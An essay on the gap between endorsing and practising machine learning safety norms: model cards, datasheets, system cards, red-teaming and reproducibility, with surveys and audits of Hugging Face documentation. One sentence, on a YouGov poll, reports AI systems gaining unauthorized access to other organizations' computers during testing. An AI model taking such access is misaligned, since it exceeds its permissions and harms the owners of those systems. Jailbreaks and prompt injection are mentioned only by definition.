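# Why machine learning endorses safety documentation, red-teaming and reproducibility more than it practices them

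## Model cards, red-teaming and reproducibility checks: what they are and why they were proposed

In machine learning, developers train a program, called a model, on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Nobody can learn much about how a large model will behave by reading its code, so outsiders have to rely on tests and on what the developers disclose. To make that reliance safer, researchers and companies have proposed documenting the data and the model, deliberately trying to make the model fail, and checking that other people can obtain the published results. These practices began as voluntary norms.

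In August 2026 Qwen, the model-building team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen3.8-27B. The model has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes in text, images and video. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a website on which developers share models, and in October Hugging Face's *Models* page showed about 7.5 million downloads. A careful outsider who was thinking of building a product on it might ask:

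- What data did the team train it on, and where did the data come from?
- Which uses did the team have in mind, and which would it advise against?
- Does the model work worse for some groups of people than for others?
- Did anyone try to make it do something harmful before the release, and what happened?
- What test result would have led the team to hold it back?
- Could someone else rerun the published tests and get the same scores?

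Qwen is fairly forthcoming about the scores. The model's page gives the software and settings behind several of the coding results. But three of the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are in-house, and the team corrected faulty tasks in another before scoring, so anyone repeating that test would also need the corrected tasks. The page has no section on training data, unsuitable uses, risks or safety tests.

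### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet stating how people made it, what it contains and what others should use it for. The idea comes from electronics, where every capacitor has a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, because a small flaw in one component can upset a whole circuit. Datasets are components of machine learning systems, but they had no standard document of this kind.

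The proposal was mainly a response to bias that had gone unnoticed. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that three commercial gender classifiers made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. Amazon had cancelled an automated hiring system that amplified gender bias.

A dataset's creators write its datasheet. Gebru and colleagues drafted dozens of questions in seven groups (motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance), which they said creators should read before collecting any data and answer as they work. They opposed automating the process because they wanted creators to reflect on their answers and perhaps change their plans. They did not offer the datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. Its main readers are people choosing a dataset, though policymakers and the people whose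 data it includes may also benefit. A datasheet can also help researchers rebuild a dataset that is no longer available.

While drafting their datasheet questions, Gebru and colleagues tried them on product teams at two large American technology companies. Even these teams, which were willing to try the form, tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section. Gebru and colleagues therefore spread those questions among the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones.

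Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a document of one or two pages that developers release with a trained model, stating its intended uses, test results, limits and risks. They complained that systematic errors in face detection, criminal justice and other applications had come to light only after deployment, when the people affected reported them.

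"Model Cards for Model Reporting" centres the card on disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for different groups, conditions and combinations of groups. It explains the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men. Similarly, separate error rates for women and for darker-skinned people can hide a high error rate for darker-skinned women.

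Mitchell and colleagues imagined model cards having readers including engineers, organizations buying models, and people harmed by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. That last hope may have been optimistic, because *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. The proposal let developers keep proprietary training data private and give only basic facts about it. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)".

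### A filled-in card and an empty one

As an example, Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a small program that detects smiles in photographs. Hugging Face's software can generate a blank card when a developer uploads a model. The uploader of one such card, *Model Card for Model ID*, never completed it and left the placeholder title in place.

| Section | Smile detector (Mitchell and colleagues) | Uncompleted card (Hugging Face) |
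|---|---|---|
| Model details | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a neural network pretrained on face recognition | "More Information Needed" |
| Intended use | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people, finding happy snapshots; unsuitable for detecting emotion | "More Information Needed" |
| Factors | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting also relevant | "More Information Needed" |
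| Metrics | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals | "More Information Needed" |
| Training data | CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs (training portion) | "More Information Needed" |
| Evaluation data | CelebA (test portion) | "More Information Needed" |
| Quantitative analyses | Each error rate by age, by gender and by both together | "More Information Needed" |
| Ethical considerations | Faces belong to public figures; no new information inferred about them | "More Information Needed" |
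| Caveats and recommendations | No data on race or skin type; gender labels only male or female | One stock sentence about making users aware of risks |

Most of the middle column takes a few minutes to write, but the quantitative row requires an experiment. Mitchell and colleagues needed photographs that annotators had already labelled by age and gender. They ran the detector on these photographs, calculated four error rates for each group, and resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty. Among people the detector classed as smiling, the share who were not smiling was much larger for older men than for any other group, which an overall score would have hidden. They could not run the same check for skin type because CelebA has no labels for it, and they recorded that gap under caveats.

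*Getting Started with Model Cards*, an account by a team that made cards for medical imaging and credit models, lists what data is required and how long the experiments take among the questions a newcomer has to ask. The work can also take several people. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides it among a developer, a project organizer and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or sociologist who can judge the model's effects on society. One person may fill all three roles, as a hobbyist presumably does. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* recommends filling in as many sections as possible but does not require a card.

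### System cards and safety frameworks

A model is often one part of a larger product. The people Meta consulted had stressed that a model's effects depend on how the wider product, or another model, uses its output. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a document that covers the whole product and is aimed at everyday users, with Instagram's feed ranking as the pilot.

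In the same year, OpenAI published a document of this kind for its image generator DALL·E 2, with more emphasis on danger. Its opening lines, preserved in the AI Incident Database, introduce it as initial findings on risks and the measures against them. OpenAI had a recent lapse to correct, having let some businesses use its language model GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. In a press article also held in the database, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team acknowledged that the commercial use and the research had happened in parallel, and that this might have to change. OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits both model cards and earlier system cards as its inspiration in a footnote.

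Today a system card is a long safety report that a developer publishes with a major model, covering tests, risks and safeguards. The developer's own staff write it, and researchers, policymakers and business customers read it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate pages on training data, health advice, false statements, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads). Cards can include unflattering results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in one set of security tests, with production safeguards switched off, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Cards from different companies are hard to compare because, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, developers often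 test different things, or run the same benchmark in different versions and settings.

A system card may describe a risk without committing anyone to act on it. Safety frameworks add that commitment. They are published policies in which a developer states which risks it will assess and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and other companies have since made similar public commitments. The frameworks are meant to settle how a developer will respond before test results arrive and a launch date puts pressure on the decision.

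Anthropic, for example, defines capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 and released it with extra biological safeguards. OpenAI's framework works similarly. The *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, reports that OpenAI rated the product "High" for biological and chemical capability, which activated a set of safeguards. The developer's staff assess the model, and its managers are the first to use the result. Outsiders can then compare the company's actions with its promises.

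### Red-teaming and reproducibility

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that they find its faults before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team played the enemy, and computer security adopted it long before machine learning did. Ordinary test questions miss faults that appear only when someone looks for them. Mitchell and colleagues included "adversarial testing", by technical and non-technical people, among the methods that should accompany a model card. The testers can be employees, hired specialists or independent groups. The developer uses their findings first, since it can still repair the model, followed by customers and regulators.

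Red-teaming results are hard for outsiders to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but how reassuring that is depends on who tried to find one, for how long and with what access. A benchmark score, by contrast, at least comes from a fixed set of tasks.

Reproducibility is the ability of other people to obtain the same result from the authors' data, code and description. The ideal is far older than computing and has no single proposer. In machine learning, conferences turned it into a procedure, most visibly with the checklist that NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced for authors in 2019. The procedure is meant to prevent published scores that nobody else can obtain because the authors left out the code, the data or a setting that mattered. Authors do the work, and reviewers and other researchers use it.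 Documentation helps. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a standard for complete releases, counts a full account of data preparation as a contribution to reproducibility. Safety reports can help too. For one visual coding benchmark in its release, the Qwen team applied modifications that Anthropic had described in an appendix to its safety report, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Tests, reports and their readers

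Testing and reporting are separate tasks, and a developer can do one without the other. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues complained that machine learning lacked both standard stress tests for its systems and standard formats for reporting the results. A model card supplies a reporting format but cannot ensure that anyone ran a good test, or any test.

One group may also run a test while another reports the result. METR, an independent research group, tested Anthropic's model for its ability to speed up AI research. The summary of Anthropic's system card covers the outcome in one sentence, which describes METR's findings as consistent with the company's own assessment. That sentence is Anthropic's report of METR's test, which is weaker evidence than METR's own account would be.

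Reports also differ in who reads them. Before OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results of the tests required by the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2025), and the public received a system card. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), who reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 empirical studies in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, insist on distinguishing documentation from transparency. A company may record everything about a system and disclose little of it. An internal record can still be useful, for instance to a compliance team deciding whether a planned product is lawful. Qwen's page gives no safety test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team ran the tests without publishing the results.

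The proposals have met with wide approval. The papers on datasheets and model cards had each gathered more than 2,000 citations by 2025, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adds a few security questions to the datasheet, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would require a datasheet for every training dataset admitted to a registry. Some developers publish system cards far longer than Mitchell and colleagues asked for. Yet a well-resourced team can release a hugely popular model with no account of its training data or risks, and an uploader can leave every field of a card blank. The puzzle is why people who agree that developers should document their models, red-team them and let others check the results so often don't do so, or do it late, thinly or in a form that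 outsiders can't verify.

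## What it means to endorse a safety norm, and what surveys measure

The gap between endorsement and practice is more or less puzzling depending on what counts as endorsement. A norm is a shared standard for what members of a group ought to do, even if nobody has written it down or enforces it. Endorsing a norm means agreeing that people should follow it, and people may express that agreement in a survey answer, a public commitment or an adopted policy. Practice is what people do, as shown by records and released artifacts rather than stated intentions.

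### Four kinds of endorsement

Some endorsements require much more effort and commitment than others. Agreeing with a norm in a survey requires almost none, because the respondent is usually anonymous, answers in seconds, and cannot be held to the answer later.

Signing a statement publicly ties a person to a view. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organizations signed the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), and a signatory who then lobbied against red lines would look foolish. But the call is for a binding international agreement, so signing it doesn't oblige anyone to test or document their own models. Signing is riskier when it means opposing an employer. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer vision project, and Google decided not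 to renew the contract, as Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues recount in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

In a public commitment, a developer states what it will do itself and how, so outsiders can later check whether it did. For example, OpenAI had announced by spring 2023 that it planned to commission third-party audits of its models, as Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues noted in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023).

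Adopting a binding internal policy is usually the most burdensome way to endorse a safety norm. Someone has to run the tests, and a bad result can delay a product or add expensive safeguards, as OpenAI's "High" rating did for ChatGPT agent. But the company can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026).

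The order is only rough, because an engineer who signs a petition against an employer may risk more than a company that issues a vague promise.

### Hard cases

A researcher can agree that "labs should" red-team their models without feeling a personal duty to do anything about it, and this position is probably common. *Elusive technologies elusive responsibilities* describes focus groups with 21 researchers in a German cluster for basic AI research. The researchers had difficulty explaining what they considered themselves responsible for, and they referred to many factors beyond their control. When YouGov asked the British public about AI systems that had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during internal testing, 56% held the company most responsible, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers.

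A researcher who agrees in a survey that companies should red-team their models is endorsing a norm for companies. That answer might predict whether the researcher would support a law on red-teaming, but it is weak evidence of whether they will fill in a model card. Leaving the card blank would be hypocritical only if the norm they endorsed also covers their own work.

A company may endorse testing but not publication. These are separate norms, much as Winecoff and Bogen separate documentation from transparency. If such a company tests its models and keeps the results private, it is doing what it said it would, even though outsiders cannot check.

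Collective statements are even harder to interpret, because the people who agree to them may not be the ones who decide whether to act on them. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting that produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. One priority is to test, before releasing a model that anyone can download, what it could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. The contributors also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers would need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt the best methods.

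The consensus appeared in July, a month before Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B without safety test results on the model's page. The consensus sets research priorities, not company policy, and an employee who contributes to a document does not commit the employer, so the release did not break a promise. As an endorsement, the consensus is closest to a signed statement. It is good evidence that specialists in many countries and companies agree on what needs work, but only weak evidence of what any one company will do.

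### The GovAI survey of 2023

Some of the highest figures for agreement come from a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. Schuett and colleagues asked experts what "AGI labs" should do. They defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and they counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the labs.

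Of the 92 experts invited from these companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere, 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The 55.4% response rate is high for a survey of AI experts. Respondents rated 50 statements about what labs should do, 20 of which they could skip, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), or chose "I don't know".

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed, and the mean rating was 1.39. A majority supported all but one of the 50 practices. Agreement reached 98% (50 of 51 respondents) for both red-teaming and third-party model audits. The table lists some of the popular and unpopular items.

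| Labs should... | People answering | Strongly agree | Agree (strongly or somewhat) | Disagree (strongly or somewhat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits of models before deployment | 51 | 84.3% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Commission external red teams before deployment | 51 | 82.4% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 51 | 74.5% | 92.2% | 3.9% |
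| Publish the results of external scrutiny | 38 | 50.0% | 89.5% | 2.6% |
| Publish the results of internal risk assessments | 37 | 54.1% | 86.5% | 2.7% |
| Treat significant updates like new models | 51 | 45.1% | 80.4% | 13.7% |
| Let researchers from other labs examine models before deployment | 39 | 17.9% | 59.0% | 15.4% |
| Avoid deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 37 | 21.6% | 56.8% | 16.2% |
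| Notify other labs before deployment | 38 | 10.5% | 42.1% | 13.2% |

Support is weaker for several of the practices that would interfere more with a lab's business. Treating updates like new models would require labs to repeat the risk assessment whenever they significantly changed a deployed model, which could be often. Publication also has weaker support than testing, with only about half of those who answered strongly agreeing, and the wording allowed labs to withhold anything that would "unduly reveal proprietary information" or create significant risk.

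The 50 statements did not mention model cards, datasheets or reproducibility. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing, respondents suggested another 50 practices, including system cards and openness about where training data comes from. The 98% figure therefore measures support for red-teaming and audits, not for documentation in general.

Schuett and colleagues also reported that lab staff agreed more on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people in civil society (1.36). They took this to suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. I expect this to surprise readers, and there is reason to doubt it.

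Averaged across items, the scores listed in the paper are roughly 1.4 for both lab staff and academics. The groups were small, with 25 lab staff and about a dozen academics, and no item showed a significant difference between them. Lab staff were less supportive of a few items that would clearly burden labs, though these differences could also be due to chance. They averaged 1.36 on pausing dangerous development, compared with 1.91 for academics, and 0.55 on notifying a government before deployment, compared with 1.45.

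### Why such figures may overstate commitment

Schuett and colleagues used a purposive sample, choosing experts with a track record in AGI safety and governance instead of drawing names at random. They acknowledge a likely bias towards people they knew. The 98% therefore comes from specialists, many of whom had chosen to work on these problems. Machine learning researchers in general might answer differently, as might the developers who upload models to Hugging Face.

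Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing. Responses were anonymous, and the median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Nobody had to rank the practices, so a respondent could strongly agree with all 50. The red-teaming statement did not include the cost of the work, how long it would delay a launch or what a lab should do if its competitors skipped it. It also had no date, so some respondents may have meant that labs should start now, and others that they should start as AGI approaches.

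Schuett and colleagues recognize most of this. They suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, but they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted to find broadly supported practices that others could turn into detailed standards. That seems fair. The survey is a reasonable guide to which standards to draft first, though it doesn't reliably predict who would spend the time or money to follow them.

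An older survey asked better questions about openness. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or at ICML, another leading conference, with a response rate of 17%. In an ordinary agreement question, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. For openness, the survey instead offered six levels, from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". For a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the top level, but only 22% did for the trained model. Respondents generally thought that researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code and training data, which another team needs to reproduce a result. A plain question about whether researchers should share their work would not have shown these differences.

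Zhang and colleagues also found that 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organization took up such work. Those who said they would resign or threaten to made up 31% of the whole sample, and those who said they would speak out publicly made up 25%. People can exaggerate their courage in a questionnaire, but an answer about one's own job is more informative than an answer about what "labs" should do.

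A similar question about red-teaming might run as follows:

- Your team's model is ready. An outside red team needs three weeks, and a competitor will launch next week. Would you recommend waiting?
- Could you make that decision yourself? If not, who could?
- Would your answer change if the competitor also waited?
- Did an outside red team test your last release before launch?

Somebody could check the last answer against records. It would also help to ask what respondents know. In the GovAI survey, a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, probably because many had never heard of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, included questions on their familiarity with safety research and tested whether particular arguments changed their views. The same method could distinguish a settled opinion about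 red-teaming from a polite first reaction.

### Newer surveys

Researchers have since surveyed much larger samples, though they have asked more about risks and responsibility than about particular safety practices. In the largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They had emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers, and the response rate was 7.6%. This group is broader than GovAI's, but people with strong views may still have been more likely to reply.

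Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. Some may not have meant themselves, since a respondent who writes theory papers may think of the "creators" as somebody else. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. When they asked what worried respondents most, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use or misuse AI. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

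Some newer survey questions include a trade-off. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to weigh a system's accuracy against an explanation of its decisions, and researchers cared less about explanation, on average, than the British public did. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. This result is more informative than agreement that "safety matters" would be, because respondents had to choose between two priorities.

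Support can also fall when a question asks what governments should require rather than what developers should do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of about 250 AI researchers on systems that might one day have subjective experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average response was 0.79 on whether developers should put safeguards in place now, but −0.09 on whether governments should pass regulation now. These results may not carry over to red-teaming, since the subject is unusual. By contrast, O'Donovan and colleagues summarize a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts shared the public's desire for more regulation.

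Thomson and colleagues surveyed 149 researchers in language processing and machine learning about reproducibility in 2022 and again in 2024. According to the summary in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), attitudes were gradually improving, but significant barriers remained.

### Subtracting practice from endorsement

One way to measure the gap between endorsement and practice is to ask the same people what they want to do and what they do. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments, but not about documentation or red-teaming. Respondents reported how often they did such research and how far they would incorporate it in their work. The gap score was the second answer minus the first. It was positive in every discipline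 and for every type of study, which suggests that researchers value this kind of research more than they practice it.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the two questions use different scales. Practice runs from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), and aspiration from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). A researcher who runs human studies whenever a project calls for them, about half the time, might answer 3 for practice and 5 for aspiration. That gives a gap score of 2, even though the researcher already does everything they want to do. Bo and colleagues also recruited largely through one conference and their own networks, and think they may have missed the strongest sceptics.

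Subtracting figures from two different groups is much worse. Suppose 98% of surveyed experts agree that developers should red-team their models, and an audit of 100 developers finds that 40 did. The difference is 58 points, but it doesn't show how many developers fail to do what they endorse, because nobody asked the developers for their views. Each row below is an invented set of 100 developers that fits both findings.

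| Developers who endorse red-teaming | Endorsers who do it | Non-endorsers who do it | Endorsers who do not do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 38 | 2 | 7 |
| 70 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 98 | 39 | 1 | 59 |

If only 45 developers endorse red-teaming, just 7 of them don't do it. The main problem then is that most developers don't accept the norm, and persuading them might help. If 98 endorse it, persuasion is pointless because something else is stopping those who endorse red-teaming but don't do it.

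The middle row shows that subtracting practice from endorsement can mislead even within one group. Endorsement is 70% and practice is 40%, a difference of 30 points, yet 50 developers endorse red-teaming without doing it. The difference undercounts them by 20 because 20 other developers red-team without endorsing it, perhaps because a customer insists.

Let *E* be the share of a group that endorses a norm and *P* the share that follows it. The share that endorses without following is *E* minus the share that does both. That overlap is at most the smaller of *E* and *P*, and at least *E* + *P* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). If *E* is 98% and *P* is 40% in the same group, the overlap is between 38% and 40%, so between 58% and 60% of the group endorses the norm without following it. The arithmetic of the original claim was therefore nearly right, but it requires both numbers to come from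 the same developers.

### Do people who fail to act really endorse the norm?

A sceptic might reply that none of these surveys matter, because people who do not act on a norm do not really endorse it. Economists make a similar inference when they work out what people want from what they choose, and they call the result a revealed preference. Applied to machine learning, the argument goes:

1. People who really endorse a norm follow it when they have the chance.
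2. Many people who say they endorse documentation, red-teaming or reproducibility have had the chance to follow these norms.
3. They have not followed them.
4. Therefore, they do not really endorse them.

The first premise has some merit, because endorsing a norm would be hard to distinguish from repeating a slogan if it never affected what anyone did.

But people often fail to do what they sincerely think they should. A researcher may believe in model cards, mean to write one, and still upload the model with the card blank. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and if it happens at all, the first premise is too strong. Regretting the lapse, or taking steps to prevent another, is a sign of it. For a company, a safety framework can be such a step. But this reply suits individuals better than organizations, because a company with a legal team and a release process cannot plausibly keep forgetting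 to do what it endorses.

The second premise fails for people who lack authority. Most of the academics who told GovAI that labs should commission red teams have no authority over a lab, and an engineer at a lab usually cannot publish its test results. Bo and colleagues interviewed researchers who faced similar limits. One had mentors who opposed working with human participants, and another planned to "shoehorn" important topics into a PhD that would still look like ordinary AI research. Money was also a barrier for one interviewee, who had to abandon a fully developed study that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. In the survey, respondents rated lack of time and funding as the barriers that affected them most.

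Other people are willing to act only if their competitors do. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during the GovAI survey, participants suggested that labs might give up profit for safety only if other labs did the same. They also mentioned fears that a less responsible developer would develop the technology first and that a record of known risks could become evidence in a lawsuit. A lab in this position may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, but until the others act, it behaves like a lab that does not care. The two labs would behave differently if the others did act, or if they had to decide whether to support a law that applied to all labs.

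Ignorance is a simpler explanation. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) suggests that developers may neglect model cards or their ethical sections because they don't know about them, find them hard to understand, are not interested or consider them irrelevant. Only the last two reasons support the sceptic, since someone who has never heard of a model card has neither endorsed nor rejected it.

Inaction alone does not show that an endorsement is insincere. The case for insincerity is much stronger when a developer understands red-teaming, controls its own releases, can afford the work and has competitors who already do it. If that developer keeps releasing models without red-teaming them, its stated support deserves little weight.

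## What it means to practice a documentation norm: audits of public model repositories

An auditor checking whether developers follow a documentation norm first has to decide what counts as following it. A lenient auditor might accept any model card, while a strict one might want evidence that the card is correct and that somebody reads it. This choice alone can move the measured compliance rate from nearly 100% to almost zero.

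Suppose a company releases a speech recognition model that works badly for people with Glasgow accents. Its documentation could reach any of these degrees:

1. A document exists. The model has a card with a name, a licence and installation instructions.
2. The safety sections contain text. Under "Limitations", the card has the sentence "This model may be biased."
3. The text is specific. The card gives error rates of 4% for speakers from London and 12% for speakers from Glasgow, and describes the recordings behind them.
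4. The information is accurate. Another team repeats the test on the same version of the model and gets similar results.
5. The card appears in time. Customers can read it before they choose a model.
6. Someone uses it. A Glasgow hospital sees the error rates and buys a different system.

The degrees don't follow a strict order, since a card can be published on time but be vague. They also differ in how hard they are to measure. Software can check whether millions of models have cards, but someone has to read the text to judge whether it is specific, and judging whether it is accurate may require a new test. Most audits therefore measure whether cards exist and which sections they contain.

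### The first large audits

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) draws on cards collected in July 2022 for all 55,280 models and 6,758 datasets then on Hugging Face. Not counting empty cards, 39.62% of the models and 28.48% of the datasets had documentation.

The team then read random samples of 378 model cards and 321 dataset cards. Of the model cards, 93.7% had a section giving basic details of the model, but only one (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. In 31% of the model cards, the section on intended use was empty. Hugging Face enforced a template for dataset cards, so all of them had the standard main headings, but 89% of the "considerations" sections, which should cover biases and limitations, were empty.

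In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) took a larger snapshot in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. They identified sections by keywords in the headings and text, and found that 74.3% of the cards covered training, but only 17.4% covered limitations, 15.4% evaluation and 2.0% environmental impact. Only about 7.5% of all the models had a limitations section. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling, while the share that covered training was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week.

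Software generated about 85% of the environmental sections. Two tools that build models automatically also insert a carbon estimate into the card, so the section exists even if the developer never thinks about emissions. This may be a good way to report a number, but it doesn't show the reflection that Gebru and colleagues hoped to prompt.

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) examined fewer documents in more detail, using 22 yes/no questions based on the original model card proposal. Their 132 documents came from 50 popular Hugging Face models, 24 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used model cards, 30 GitHub projects that did not mention model cards, and 28 company models. Of these documents, 32% named uses to avoid and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems,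 and fewer than 10% gave any measurements of them.

The Hugging Face cards were particularly poor. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias, and Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the cards on the developers' behalf. On average, the cards contained about as much of the recommended information as the GitHub pages that never mentioned model cards.

Even these figures are generous. Bhat and colleagues checked only whether information was present, because their raters had found it too hard to agree on its quality. One card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", which states the language but not whether the model suits news, reviews or casual speech. By contrast, Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people in images, states that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, in poor light, or when more than 20% of the object is hidden.

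### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Almost all popular models now have a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498 (99.6%). They report "safety-specific fields" for 75.2% of the models. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with a model. Qwen has such a policy on its website, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because Qwen's model cards and licences don't refer to it.

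Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's data, licence, documentation and other components. Erfan and colleagues used a free tool to generate one for each model from its public page, then counted the fields the tool had filled. The tool found dataset information for 39.35% of models, technical limitations for 16.74% and safety-risk assessment for 9.76%.

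Two smaller studies looked more closely at content. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 varied Hugging Face cards, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. *Model Cards Revisited* compared ten cards with 43 ethical requirements drawn mostly from published guidelines. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results. Only one described measures to make the model safer, and none described how the developers had protected the privacy of the people in the data.

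All these audits mainly judge the card itself. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, also followed its links. They examined 26 models that write computer code on 20 aspects of "ethical sourcing", including privacy, fairness, energy use and the pay of human workers. For each aspect, a language model answered five questions about a document:

- Does it mention the aspect at all?
- Does it go beyond asserting that someone considered the aspect?
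- Does it specify an object, process or party?
- Could an outsider identify that thing?
- Does it provide something checkable, such as a link or a figure?

The score is the number of consecutive "yes" answers. It matched human judgments exactly in about 76% of cases. The cards alone averaged 1.77 out of 5 and contained no evidence for 55% of the combinations of model and aspect. When Xu and colleagues added the technical papers, dataset pages and other documents the cards referred to, the average rose to 2.82 and the share with no evidence fell to 34%.

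An empty field is therefore weak evidence that a developer disclosed nothing. The tool that Erfan and colleagues used reported energy consumption as missing for one version of OLMo 2, an open language model, although the technical paper gives it as 131 megawatt-hours. Bhat and colleagues generally gave no credit for information in linked papers, because a model card is supposed to put the essentials in one place. That is a reasonable way to measure what a busy reader would see. Xu and colleagues also made a reasonable choice in measuring what a determined reader could find.

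Rates can differ between audits because the audits use different criteria or because they examine different models. The table below mostly avoids this problem by taking a loose and a strict criterion from the same audit.

| Audit | Looser criterion | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues, 378 model cards | Has a section on model details: 93.7% | Has a section on ethical considerations: 0.3% |
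| Liang and colleagues, 74,970 models | Has a card: 42.8% | Has a card with a limitations section: about 7.5% |
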